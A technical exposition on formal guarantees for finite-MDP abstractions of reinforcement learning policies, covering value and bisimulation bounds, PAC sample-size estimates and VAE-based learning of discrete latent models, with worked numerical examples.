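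### The constant $K_V$

For a finite MDP, Delgrange and colleagues set

$$K_V = \min\left\{ \frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma},\; \frac{K_R}{1-\gamma K_P} \right\}.$$

All the quantities refer to the finite MDP under the chosen policy. $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward in any abstract state, $K_R$ is the largest difference between the rewards of two abstract states, and $K_P$ is the largest total variation distance between two rows of the transition matrix.

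The expression with $R_{\max}$ can be too small by a factor of two. It bounds the magnitude of a value, but the duality inequality depends on the largest difference between two values. For example, values with magnitude at most 5 can differ by 10.

The bound computed with the formula for $K_V$ can be smaller than the actual value gap. Suppose there are two states with rewards 1/2 and −1/2 and a discount factor of 0.1. The original model switches states with probability 0.99 at each step, while the finite MDP always stays in the same state. The values are ±0.455 in the original and ±0.556 in the finite MDP, a gap of 0.100. The reward loss is zero, the transition loss is 0.99, and the formula gives $K_V = 0.556$, so the bound is 0.061.

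Using $K_R/(1-\gamma K_P)$ alone fixes the problem. In the counterexample, this expression is 1.11 and the bound becomes 0.122. Dropping the other expression doesn't loosen the bound, because $K_R$ is at most $2R_{\max}$ and $K_P$ is at most 1, so $K_R/(1-\gamma K_P)$ never exceeds the corrected version, $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. An engineer who has already computed $\bar V$ for every abstract state can tighten the bound further by using the difference between its largest and smallest values instead.

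In the worst case, $K_V$ is $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ enters the bound twice. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a transition loss of 0.01 gives a bound of 99, although all values lie between −50 and 50.

### Discounted reachability

The bound for reachability is simpler. In a target state, the value is 1 in both models, because the encoder preserves labels. Everywhere else, the value is $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state, with no reward to mispredict. All values lie between 0 and 1, so a constant of 1 replaces $K_V$, and the average gap is at most

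$$\frac{\gamma L_P}{1-\gamma}.$$

The same bound applies to reaching a goal without entering a hazard, since the value in a hazard is 0 in both models. Two reachability values can't differ by more than 1, so the bound is informative only if $L_P < (1-\gamma)/\gamma$. This threshold is 0.11 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.010 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

This example changes the two-cell system from the previous section so that it returns to $z = 0.1$ one step after each failure. The system then cycles through five states, so it spends a fifth of its time in each. The table below uses $\gamma = 0.9$ and treats failure as the target. The row error is the total variation distance between the true row and the finite MDP's row.

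| $z$ | Cell | Row error | True value | Value in the finite MDP | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $A$ | 0.5 | 0.656 | 0.669 | 0.013 |
| 0.35 | $A$ | 0.5 | 0.729 | 0.669 | 0.060 |
| 0.6 | $B$ | 0.5 | 0.810 | 0.818 | 0.008 |
| 0.85 | $B$ | 0.5 | 0.900 | 0.818 | 0.082 |
| 1.10 | failed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.4 | | | 0.033 |

The transition loss is 0.4, so the bound is $0.9 \times 0.4/0.1 = 3.6$. The true average gap is about 0.033, which makes the bound roughly 110 times larger than the gap. The bound is uninformative because no gap can exceed 1.

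The bound is loose partly because it allows misplaced probability to change the value by as much as 1, while the values of $A$ and $B$ differ by only 0.149 and those of $B$ and failure by 0.182. Using these actual differences lowers the bound from 3.6 to 0.595. The derivation also lets errors accumulate after a failure, although both models agree on the value there. Stopping at the failure lowers the bound to 0.139. The remaining looseness arises because the finite MDP may enter $B$ too early at 0.1 and too late at 0.35. These errors partly cancel in the values, but the bound adds their sizes.

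The example does not strictly satisfy the ergodicity assumption. The system repeats a cycle of five steps, so the probability of being in a particular state does not converge, and the definition that Delgrange and colleagues use excludes such cycles. The loss of 0.4 is therefore a long-run average over the cycle. The bound still holds because its derivation requires only a distribution that stays the same after one step, and equal weights on the five states give one.

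### What an average hides

If the policy visits a region once in 1,000 steps, the finite MDP can be completely wrong there while the transition loss rises by only 0.001. Suppose a warehouse robot enters a shortcut this often, always collides on the next step, and then restarts in the main corridor. The finite MDP predicts that the robot returns safely from the shortcut, and all its other rows are correct.

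With $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound on the average gap is 0.009, and the actual average gap is 0.0089. The general formula therefore can't be improved much without further assumptions, even though it was far too loose for the two-cell example. Yet in the finite MDP the robot never collides, while in reality it is certain to collide eventually. Inside the shortcut, the discounted value is 0.9 in the original and 0 in the finite MDP.

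The average gap is small partly because the robot spends most of its time in the corridor, and partly because discounting gives little weight to collisions hundreds of steps away. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the average gap rises to 0.50 and the bound to 0.999. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the bound grows without limit, so it gives no information about the undiscounted probability of ever colliding.

The worst-case loss would reveal the error, since it equals 1 whenever a single row is completely wrong. But the worst-case bound is then 9 for $\gamma = 0.9$, which is uninformative for every state, including those with accurate values.

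An average bound limits how common large errors are. If the average gap is at most 0.009, the policy spends at most 1.8 per cent of its time in states where the gap exceeds 0.5, since a larger share would push the average above 0.009. The bound is much weaker for any particular state $s$, where the gap can be as large as the average gap divided by $\xi(s)$, the share of time the policy spends there.

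A specification usually concerns the initial state, where the bound can be much looser than the bound on the average gap. If every episode starts in the same state and lasts 200 steps, the system spends 1/200 of its time in that state, so a bound of 0.009 on the average gap becomes a bound of 1.8 there. In the two-cell example, the bound grows by a factor of only 5, but that still raises it from 3.6 to 18.

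### Bisimulation and its distance

A value bound covers one reward function or one reachability query, while bisimulation covers all the properties of a suitable logic at once. A bisimulation is a grouping of states that meets the per-action lumpability condition of the previous section, with equal rewards and labels within each group. Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation puts them in the same group. To compare an original state with an abstract one, Delgrange and colleagues treat the two models as a single process containing the states of both. They also allow rewards or labels to be dropped from the definition when only the other matters.

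Bisimilarity is all or nothing: a state with a crash probability of 0.100 and one with 0.101 are not bisimilar. A bisimulation distance makes the comparison gradual. For a fixed policy and a definition based on labels, it satisfies

$$d(s,t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ and } t \text{ have different labels,} \\ \gamma\, W_d\big(P_\pi(\cdot \mid s), P_\pi(\cdot \mid t)\big) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

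The distance $d$ appears on both sides because $W_d$ uses $d$ to measure how far probability moves. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side, starting from $d = 0$, converges to the only solution.

If two deterministic runs first show different labels after $k$ steps, their starting states are at distance $\gamma^k$. In the two-cell example, the system fails after one step from 0.85 but not from 0.6, so these states are at distance $\gamma = 0.9$. It fails after three steps from 0.35 and after four from 0.1, so those states are at distance $0.9^3 = 0.729$.

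A second version replaces labels with rewards:

$$d_R(s,t) = (1-\gamma)\,|R_\pi(s) - R_\pi(t)| + \gamma\, W_{d_R}\big(P_\pi(\cdot \mid s), P_\pi(\cdot \mid t)\big).$$

Both distances limit differences in value. Discounted reachability values differ by at most $d(s,t)$, and expected discounted rewards differ by at most $d_R(s,t)/(1-\gamma)$.

### An original state and its abstract state

Computing these distances for a continuous environment is usually impractical, but the losses limit them. Delgrange and colleagues prove that, on average over the states that the latent policy visits,

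$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \xi}\, d(s, \phi(s)) \le \frac{\gamma L_P}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \xi}\, d_R(s, \phi(s)) \le L_R + \frac{\gamma L_P K_R}{1-\gamma K_P}.$$

The proof follows that of the value bound. It compares one step, uses stationarity to show that the average on the left-hand side of the inequality also appears on the right, and solves for that average.

The label bound equals the reachability bound, although it covers many more properties. In the two-cell example, both are 3.6. Solving the equation for $d$ gives an actual average distance of 0.69, about 20 times the average gap in the value of failure. The finite MDP is a poor copy of the original because it randomizes a failure that happens on a fixed schedule. In this example, the discounted reachability value reflects little of that difference, but a query about failing at exactly the fourth step would reveal it.

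Delgrange and colleagues restated the result in 2023 as a single, looser bound, $(L_R + \gamma L_P)/(1-\gamma)$, and described it as measuring the quality of the abstraction. For example, with $\gamma = 0.9$, $L_R = 0.02$, $L_P = 0.1$, $K_R = 0.5$ and $K_P = 0.8$, the 2021 bound for rewards is 0.18 and the 2023 bound is 1.1. The distance never exceeds 1, so only the 2021 bound is informative here.

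### Two original states with the same abstract state

It is also useful to know whether the states in one cell behave alike, which the 2023 paper calls the quality of the representation. For any two original states with $\phi(s) = \phi(t)$, Delgrange and colleagues give the bound

$$d(s,t) \le \frac{\gamma L_P}{1-\gamma} \left( \frac{1}{\xi(s)} + \frac{1}{\xi(t)} \right).$$

Similar bounds hold for $d_R$ and for differences in value. The proof adds the distance from $s$ to the shared abstract state and the distance from that state to $t$. Each distance is at most the average distance divided by the probability of $s$ or $t$, respectively, as for the initial state above.

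These inverse probabilities make the bound weak even in a finite environment. In the two-cell example, each state has probability 1/5, so the bound on the distance between states 0.1 and 0.35 is $3.6 \times 10 = 36$, while their actual distance is 0.729. If the policy visits each of two states once in 1,000 steps, the factor of 10 becomes 2,000.

In a continuous environment, a single state usually has probability zero, which makes the factor infinite and the bound uninformative. Gelada and colleagues' average bound on value differences has the same factor, but they assume discrete state spaces unless they state otherwise. Delgrange and colleagues apply the bound to continuous environments, where it is informative only for states with positive probability, such as a fixed starting state.

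Interpreting $\xi(s)$ as a probability density does not make the bound valid. Suppose the policy's states are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the density is 1 everywhere. If a single state is at distance 1 from its abstract state and all others are at distance 0, the average distance is 0. Dividing this average by the density would give a bound of 0 for the state whose distance is 1.

Worst-case losses avoid the problem. Gelada and colleagues use a version of the reward distance that takes the largest difference over actions at every step. For any two states with the same code, they show that this distance is at most

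$$2\left( L_R^\infty + \frac{\gamma L_P^\infty K_R}{1-\gamma K_P} \right).$$

This holds for every pair of states, however rarely the policy visits them. But no finite sample can establish the largest loss over infinitely many states without further assumptions about how the losses vary from state to state.

Average losses still support a statement about typical pairs. Choose $s$ according to the stationary distribution, then choose $t$ from the same cell in proportion to how often the policy visits the states there. The state $t$ then also has the stationary distribution, so both are on average within $\gamma L_P/(1-\gamma)$ of their shared abstract state. By the triangle inequality,

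$$\mathbb{E}\, d(s,t) \le \frac{2\gamma L_P}{1-\gamma}.$$

This bound contains no inverse probabilities and applies to continuous states. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a transition loss of 0.01, two states chosen this way are on average at most 0.18 apart. A cell can still contain a few rarely visited states that behave quite differently from the rest.

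## Estimating the bounds from sampled steps

An engineer who can only run a policy in the environment cannot measure the transition loss directly. The finite MDP's transition probabilities are known, but estimating the true distribution over next cells requires many next states sampled from exactly the same state and action, and a recorded run usually contains only one.

Gelada and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming a deterministic environment, where a single next state determines the whole distribution. To allow stochastic environments, Delgrange and colleagues replaced the loss in 2021 with an upper bound that can be estimated from one next state per step.

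### An upper bound from one next state

Suppose the original model moves from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$. A distribution that puts all its probability on the cell $\phi(s')$ differs from the finite MDP's row by $1 - \bar P(\phi(s') \mid \phi(s), a)$ in total variation. This is the probability that the finite MDP gave to all the other cells. Its average over the policy's steps is an upper bound on the transition loss:

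$$L_P \le L_P^{\uparrow} = \mathbb{E}\big[1 - \bar P(\phi(s') \mid \phi(s), a)\big].$$

The inequality holds because the true distribution is an average of such one-cell distributions, and the distance to an average is never more than the average distance. From $T$ recorded steps, the estimate is

$$\hat L_P = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[1 - \bar P(\phi(s_{t+1}) \mid \phi(s_t), a_t)\big].$$

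For example, if three sampled steps enter cells to which the finite MDP assigns probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the estimate is $(0.1 + 0.4 + 0.7)/3 = 0.4$.

The reward loss is easier to estimate. If the reward depends only on the state and action, the engineer can estimate the loss by averaging the absolute differences between observed and predicted rewards. If the reward also depends on the next state, this average is again only an upper bound on the loss.

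### How randomness inflates the estimate

Suppose that at each step the original model moves to one of two cells with probability 1/2 each, and the finite MDP has the same probabilities. The finite MDP is exact, so the true loss is 0. But whichever cell comes next, its probability under the finite MDP is 1/2, so every step adds 1/2 to the sum and the estimate is 1/2, no matter how much data is collected.

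In general, let $p_i$ be the true probability of cell $i$ and $q_i$ the predicted one. The true distance is $1 - \sum_i \min(p_i, q_i)$, and the upper bound is $1 - \sum_i p_i q_i$. The excess is therefore

$$\sum_i \big[\min(p_i, q_i) - p_i q_i\big].$$

For an exact row, the excess is $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$, which is 0.9 when there are ten equally likely next cells. Even the fast machine's mildly random row (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) gives 0.183. If the machine restarts after each goal or failure, it spends 90.9 per cent of its time in "running", so an exact finite MDP has an estimated loss of 0.167. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the reachability bound is then 1.5, which is uninformative even though the true gap is zero.

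The excess is zero if either distribution is deterministic, so it arises only when both the finite MDP and the original model are random. Delgrange and colleagues attribute it to randomness in the finite MDP's rows, and expect the true loss to often be lower than the estimate. But in the two-cell example, the finite MDP is random and the original model is deterministic, so the true loss equals the upper bound, at 0.4. The same applies to most steps of a task like CartPole, whose physics is deterministic, so a high estimate there mostly reflects real abstraction error.

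The recorded cells are not enough to determine which part of an estimate is excess. Suppose a second machine tosses each coin one step in advance and stores the result in its state. It produces the same random sequence of cells as the first machine, but each of its states determines the next cell. The finite MDP omits the stored result, so the MDP's true loss for this machine is 1/2. No method that uses only cells and actions can distinguish the two machines. $L_P^{\uparrow}$ is the largest true loss consistent with the one-step cell data.

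### Repeated draws from a neural world model

If the original model is a neural world model, the engineer can get a better estimate by drawing several successors from the same latent vector. The engineer then compares the observed frequencies of the next cells with the finite MDP's row and averages the distances over many latent vectors. For the fair coin and its exact model, the expected result falls towards the true loss of 0 as the number of draws per vector grows.

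| Draws per latent vector | Expected estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.040 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 |

The first row is the estimate of Delgrange and colleagues. By the same argument as before, the expected result is an upper bound on the loss for any number of draws. Rows with more successors need more draws. With ten equally likely next cells, the result is still about 0.12 after 100 draws.

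### The number of steps

Delgrange and colleagues give a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, which means that an estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of its target with probability at least $1-\delta$. It rests on Hoeffding's inequality. If $T$ independent values lie between 0 and 1, their average differs from its expected value by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2T\varepsilon^2}$. Two estimates, one for each loss, can go wrong, so the total probability is at most $4e^{-2T\varepsilon^2}$. This is at most $\delta$ if

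$$T \ge \frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.005$, the formula gives $6.685/0.0002$, or about 33,400 steps. This number doesn't depend on the number of states or the dimension of the environment, because the engineer estimates only two averages. Learning an accurate table takes far more data than testing one. However, the guarantee applies to $L_P^{\uparrow}$, so it does not reduce the excess from randomness.

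A small error in the losses becomes a large error in the value bound. If each estimated loss is off by $\varepsilon'$, the bound $(L_R + \gamma K_V L_P)/(1-\gamma)$ is off by up to

$$\frac{(1 + \gamma K_V)\,\varepsilon'}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $K_V = 1$, an error of 0.01 in the losses can therefore shift the bound by 1.99. To keep the shift below $\varepsilon$, the engineer needs $\varepsilon' = \varepsilon(1-\gamma)/(1+\gamma K_V)$. Since the number of steps grows with $1/\varepsilon'^2$, the requirement becomes

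$$T \ge \frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2} \cdot \frac{(1+\gamma K_V)^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The table uses $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.005$ again. The larger value of $K_V$ for each discount factor is the worst case, $1/(1-\gamma)$.

| $\gamma$ | $K_V$ | Added factor | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 361 | 12 million |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10,000 | 334 million |
| 0.99 | 1 | 39,601 | 1.3 billion |
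| 0.99 | 100 | 100 million | 3.3 trillion |

An error of 0.01 is strict for discounted rewards, which can range from −50 to 50 when $\gamma = 0.99$. Allowing an error of 1, or one per cent of that range, reduces the number of steps needed from 1.3 billion to 132,000. More steps reduce the sampling error, but the bound can still be large. If the estimated transition loss is 0.5, the reachability bound for $\gamma = 0.99$ is 49.5 plus the sampling error, so there is no reason to collect a billion steps to reduce that error.

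### Later sample-size bounds

Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, keep the same estimator but need fewer steps for reachability. They train a separate policy and finite MDP for each room of a building, then compute a plan for moving between rooms. There is no reward loss to estimate, and only an underestimate of the transition loss would invalidate the bound, so they require

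$$T \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

For $\gamma = 0.99$ and the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, this is 265 million steps, a fifth of the earlier figure.

They also bound the gap at the start of an episode. They assume that every episode ends in a special reset state, from which the environment draws a new starting state. The reset state has a positive share of the policy's time, $\xi_{\text{reset}}$, even if the starting states vary continuously. The gap between the expected values at the start is at most

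$$\frac{L_P}{\xi_{\text{reset}}(1-\gamma)},$$

where $1/\xi_{\text{reset}}$ is the average episode length. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and episodes of 100 steps on average, the bound is informative only if the transition loss is below 0.0001.

The engineer must now estimate the reset frequency as well, and the paper's sample-size formula for this case contains an error. If the estimated loss is 0.00005, the bound for these episodes is 0.5. To limit the sampling error in the bound to 0.01 with $\delta = 0.005$, the formula in the theorem requires about 30,000 steps. With that many steps, however, the estimated loss can still be off by about 0.01, which can shift the bound by 100. The formula at the end of the proof has an additional factor of $\xi_{\text{reset}}^2\varepsilon^2$ in the denominator and requires about 3 trillion steps.

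Delgrange and colleagues leave tighter bounds to future work. *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2025) presents the room-based framework again. Its contributions include PAC bounds on the value gap, and it has a second case study in the video game Doom.

Much of the cost comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the largest variance that values between 0 and 1 can have. Bernstein's inequality uses the actual variance $\sigma^2$. For a one-sided error of $\varepsilon'$, it requires

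$$T \ge \ln(1/\delta)\left(\frac{2\sigma^2}{\varepsilon'^2} + \frac{2}{3\varepsilon'}\right).$$

If $L_P^{\uparrow}$ is 0.005, the variance is at most 0.005, and 5.3 million steps are enough instead of 265 million. Some versions use the sample variance and need slightly more steps. Using the variance saves the most steps when the loss is small, which is also when the value bound is informative. It does not reduce the excess that randomness causes.

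### Successive steps are not independent

Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities assume independent values, but each step of a run begins where the last one ended. Ergodicity does not make neighbouring steps independent, although Delgrange and colleagues rely on it in the proof of their 2021 guarantee to treat the steps as independent draws from the stationary distribution "in the limit". The 2024 paper assumes the run is already stationary, which removes the effect of the starting state but not the dependence.

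Suppose a robot works in two warehouse halls and changes halls with probability 1/100,000 at each step. The finite MDP is accurate in one hall and completely wrong in the other. The robot spends half its time in each, so the transition loss is 0.5. A stationary run of 33,400 steps stays in a single hall with probability 0.72, and half of those runs are in the accurate hall. The engineer therefore has a 0.36 probability of seeing only the accurate hall and estimating a loss of about 0, although under the guarantee an error above 0.01 should occur in at most 0.5 per cent of cases.

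Versions of Hoeffding's inequality for Markov chains account for dependence between steps by multiplying the required number of steps by about $(1+\lambda)/(1-\lambda)$, where $1-\lambda$ is the spectral gap, which measures how fast the chain mixes. In the warehouse, $\lambda = 0.99998$ and the factor is about 100,000, so the requirement rises from 33,400 steps to 3.3 billion. In an unknown environment, the engineer must assume or estimate a lower limit for the spectral gap.

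Episodes offer a simpler solution if each one starts afresh from the same distribution, because whole episodes are then independent. The engineer can average the loss within each episode and apply Hoeffding's inequality to these averages. If each episode lasts 200 steps, the 33,400 steps contain only 167 episodes, and the error is guaranteed to be at most 0.14 instead of 0.01. To reach 0.01, the engineer needs 33,400 episodes, or 6.7 million steps. This method does not require assuming anything about mixing or waiting for the run to become stationary.

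### The policy and the table must stay fixed

The guarantee applies to one latent policy, one encoder and one transition table, all chosen before sampling starts. The engineer can't estimate the loss from the data used to train the table, because a table that has memorized that data would have an estimated loss of 0.

The new steps must also come from the latent policy. During training, Delgrange and colleagues store transitions in a replay buffer while the policy changes and sometimes takes random actions to explore, so an average over this buffer would estimate the loss under a mixture of policies. Changing where episodes start can also change the loss, even if the policy stays the same. The 2024 paper warns that the losses measured in separate rooms may be unrelated to the loss in the whole building, because the plan determines how the agent enters each room.

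Choosing among several models requires a further correction. Delgrange and colleagues computed the estimates throughout training with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.005$, for five training runs per environment, and selected models partly by these estimates. Any estimate can be wrong, and selecting the lowest favours those that are too low by chance. With 100 candidates, the guaranteed probability that all the estimates are accurate falls to 0.5. Dividing $\delta$ by 100 restores the original confidence but raises the number of independent steps needed per candidate from 33,400 to 56,400. An engineer who repeatedly checks a growing sample and stops once the estimate is low enough must likewise divide $\delta$ among the checks.

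## Variational autoencoders that learn a finite MDP

The bounds of the last two sections apply to any encoder and transition table but are informative only if the transition loss is small. Neither k-means nor image reconstruction is designed to reduce this loss. A variational autoencoder (VAE) can learn the encoder and the transition probabilities together. As in Dreamer, the training loss compares the encoder's distribution over codes with the distribution another network predicts from the previous code. If the codes are short strings of bits, the learned model is a finite MDP.

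### Variational state tabulation

Corneil, Gerstner and Brea (2018), in *Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Variational State Tabulation*, trained such a model to make planning faster. They wanted to use prioritized sweeping, a form of value iteration that first updates the states whose values are changing most. Prioritized sweeping needs a table of states that recur, but in their three-dimensional mazes the agent saw an image identical to one from an earlier episode at most 0.3 per cent of the time. Their method, VaST, encodes each image as 32 bits, so that similar views can share a code.

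VaST's planner uses counts of transitions between codes instead of predictions from the network that VaST trains to predict the next code. Corneil and colleagues explain that this network learns slowly, treats the bits of the next code as independent and works with softened bits between 0 and 1. So they take the more probable value of each bit and count transitions between the resulting codes. The program updates these counts as the encoder changes. If the agent passed through codes A, B and C, and the encoder later assigns D to the middle image, the program deletes the transitions A→B and B→C and adds A→D and D→C.

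The table lets a single experience change the agent's plans. In one test, Corneil and colleagues trained agents for 400,000 steps in an H-shaped maze. They then added a teleporter at a dead end and led each agent through it once. The agents began using this shortcut regularly after about 20,000 more steps on average. Without the demonstration, only two of five agents found it.

In a complex maze, agents with 64-bit codes learned faster at first but ended with lower scores than agents with 32-bit codes. Smaller mazes needed only 8 to 16 bits. VaST also learned to play Pong, and it learned faster when the encoder received the last four images instead of one, since a single image doesn't show which way the ball is moving. It had less success on other Atari games. Corneil and colleagues suspect that in many of them each state has only one predecessor, so different trajectories never lead to the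 same state and a table can't combine what was learned from them.

VaST has no labels and no bound on its errors. If the agent has never tried an action under the current code, it estimates the action's value by averaging over the codes that differ in the fewest bits. This estimate is reasonable for an agent that can try the action and observe the result, but model checking would require the transition probabilities for that code and action.

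### Inputs and outputs of the VAE-MDP

Delgrange and colleagues built on VaST to obtain a model for verification, and published their method, the VAE-MDP, at AAAI 2022. It uses the recorded steps of a trained policy to learn an encoder, a finite MDP over the codes, and a latent policy that imitates the trained one. For tasks with continuous actions, it also learns an action decoder that turns an abstract action into a real one.

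The method also trains a state decoder, which reconstructs a state from its code. An engineer can use the decoder to see what sort of state a code represents, but neither the model checker nor the latent policy needs it.

### Distortion and rate

The training loss is the sum of two parts, the distortion $D$ and the rate $R$. Let $c$ and $c'$ be the codes of a state $s$ and the next state $s'$, and let $b$ be the abstract action that stands for the recorded action $a$. The distortion measures how badly the model reconstructs the recorded step:

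$$D = -\mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(s' \mid c') + \ln \psi(a \mid c, b) + \ln p(r \mid c, b)\big],$$

where $\psi$ is the action decoder and $r$ the reward. The rate measures how badly the model predicts the codes:

$$R = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\phi(\cdot \mid s') \,\|\, \bar P(\cdot \mid c, b)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot \mid c, a) \,\|\, \bar\pi(\cdot \mid c)\big)\big].$$

The first term compares the encoder's distribution over the next code with the finite MDP's prediction. The second compares the abstract action that an action encoder $q$ assigns to the recorded action with the one that the latent policy $\bar\pi$ chooses. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/q_i)$. If the encoder gives all its probability to one code, the first divergence is $-\ln$ of the probability the finite MDP gives that code.

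When the actions are already discrete, the method keeps them and trains the latent policy to predict the recorded action directly, with a term $-\ln \bar\pi(a \mid c)$ in the distortion. The rate here compares the next code with the average of the finite MDP's rows over the latent policy's actions. This average doesn't determine the individual rows. For example, if the policy goes left and right equally often, swapping the rows for "left" and "right" leaves the average unchanged. Counting transitions after training, as in VaST, removes this ambiguity.

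The encoder must trade off distortion against rate. A code that records nothing about the state is perfectly predictable, but recording enough detail for an accurate reconstruction makes the code harder to predict.

The rate can also favor separate codes for states with different futures, while nothing in the k-means or VQ-VAE objective does this. In the drone example, suppose that labels distinguish a crash from a safe flight. If the two positions near the post share a code, the model can only give each outcome a probability of 1/2, so the next step adds $\ln 2 = 0.69$ nats to the rate. Separate codes remove this increase if the earlier state determined which position the drone would reach. But if the drone passes the post only once in 1,000 steps, merging the positions adds only 0.0007 nats to the average rate per step.

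If a random gust decides between the two positions, giving them separate codes does not reduce the rate. The model incurs the same 0.69 nats one step earlier, when it has to predict which of the two codes comes next. Separate codes therefore improve the objective only through slightly better reconstruction, even though their true transition loss is 0, while a shared code has an error of 0.5 each time the drone passes the post.

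### From divergence to total variation

The bounds on values need the total variation distance, not the KL divergence. Pinsker's inequality connects the two:

$$d_{TV}(p,q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}.$$

For the distributions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3), the divergence is 0.116 nats, so the inequality bounds the total variation distance by 0.24, and the actual distance is 0.20. The inequality becomes uninformative once the divergence reaches 2, because total variation distance never exceeds 1. For larger divergences, *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) recommends the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, whose bound $\sqrt{1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}$ stays below 1.

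A small divergence therefore implies a small distance. But with $\gamma = 0.99$, the reachability bound is informative only for transition losses below about 0.01, and Pinsker's inequality guarantees such a loss only if the average divergence is at most $2 \times 0.01^2 = 0.0002$ nats.

For an encoder without randomness, the relation is exact. If the finite MDP gave probability $p$ to the code that came next, the divergence is $-\ln p$ and the total variation distance is $1 - p = 1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$. Averaging over steps gives

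$$L_P^{\uparrow} \le 1 - e^{-R_P},$$

where $R_P$ is the average divergence between the next code and the finite MDP's row for the chosen action, and $L_P^{\uparrow}$ is the upper bound on the transition loss from the previous section. This is tighter than Pinsker's inequality, but randomness inflates it just as it inflates $L_P^{\uparrow}$.

Training still doesn't guarantee a small transition loss. It minimizes a sum that includes the rate and the reconstruction error, so the rate may end up higher if that improves the reconstruction enough. The recorded steps also come from the original policy, while the bounds apply to the states that the latent policy visits.

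The encoder's randomness causes another gap. Suppose the encoder assigns the next state to one of two codes, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the finite MDP predicts the same probabilities, so the divergence is zero. The finished encoder always returns the more probable code, so both probabilities in the finite MDP's row are off by 0.4.

Delgrange and colleagues acknowledge that replacing the Wasserstein distance with the KL divergence loses the guarantee, though they found the divergence a good proxy in practice. They instead get the guarantee by measuring the finished model's losses on sampled steps.

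### Binary codes with label bits

Each code is a string of bits, some of which are reserved for labels. The method copies the state's labels into these bits and trains the encoder to fill in the rest. States with different labels therefore never share a code, as the bounds require. The method assumes a known labelling function that computes the labels from the original state, both during training and when the latent policy runs.

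| Task | Bits | Label bits | Learned bits | Possible codes | Abstract actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 9 | 2 | 7 | 512 | as in the original |
| MountainCar | 10 | 3 | 7 | 1,024 | as in the original |
| Acrobot | 13 | 7 | 6 | 8,192 | as in the original |
| Pendulum | 13 | 4 | 9 | 8,192 | 3 |
| LunarLander | 16 | 6 | 10 | 65,536 | 5 |

Delgrange and colleagues chose these sizes so that a model checker could handle the resulting MDP. In CartPole, the two labels record whether the cart's position and the pole's angle are safe. In LunarLander, the labels include an unsafe angle, contact with the ground and landing too fast.

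Labels also contribute to the discretization. Six of Acrobot's seven labels record the signs of quantities such as a joint's angular velocity, so they divide the state space into a coarse grid before the encoder learns anything. A specification may need only the label for the target, but the others force the encoder to keep distinctions that training might otherwise drop.

### Relaxed sampling

The encoder network outputs a number $x$ for each learned bit. The model samples the bit by adding noise $L$ from a logistic distribution to $x$ and returning 1 if $x + L$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The bit is then 1 with the intended probability, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, but the sampling step gives no useful gradient, as with Dreamer's categorical variables.

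The relaxed Bernoulli distribution replaces this sharp threshold with a smooth curve:

$$\hat z = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x+L)/\lambda}}.$$

The parameter $\lambda$ is called the temperature, and lowering it moves the result closer to 0 or 1. If $x + L = 0.8$, the result is 0.77 at a temperature of 2/3 and 0.9997 at a temperature of 0.1. This method uses the exact gradient of the smoothed function, but the values it passes on are only approximately bits. The straight-through estimator passes on exact bits and approximates the gradient instead.

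For abstract actions, the method uses the corresponding trick for a choice among several options, the Gumbel-softmax. The network gives each action $k$ a score $\alpha_k$. Adding noise $G_k = -\ln(-\ln \epsilon_k)$, with $\epsilon_k$ uniform between 0 and 1, and picking the largest sum would select each action with the right probability. The relaxed version instead gives every action a weight:

$$w_k = \frac{e^{(\alpha_k + G_k)/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{(\alpha_j + G_j)/\lambda}}.$$

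For three actions with sums 1.2, 0.7 and −0.5, a temperature of 0.5 gives weights of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.02. At a temperature of 0.1, the first action's weight rises to about 0.993.

Delgrange and colleagues lower the temperatures slowly during training. The encoder's temperature starts at 2/3 and is still about 0.25 after a million steps, so the other networks train on softened bits that they will not receive in the finished model. For the evaluation, they switch to bits that are exactly 0 or 1. Their network also predicts each bit independently, so they rebuild the transition table by counting transitions over 200,000 simulated steps.

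### Posterior collapse

Training often reaches a degenerate solution, called posterior collapse, in which the encoder gives every state the same code. The rate is then zero and the distortion is high. But early in training the decoders can't yet make much use of the code, so losing its information increases the distortion only slightly.

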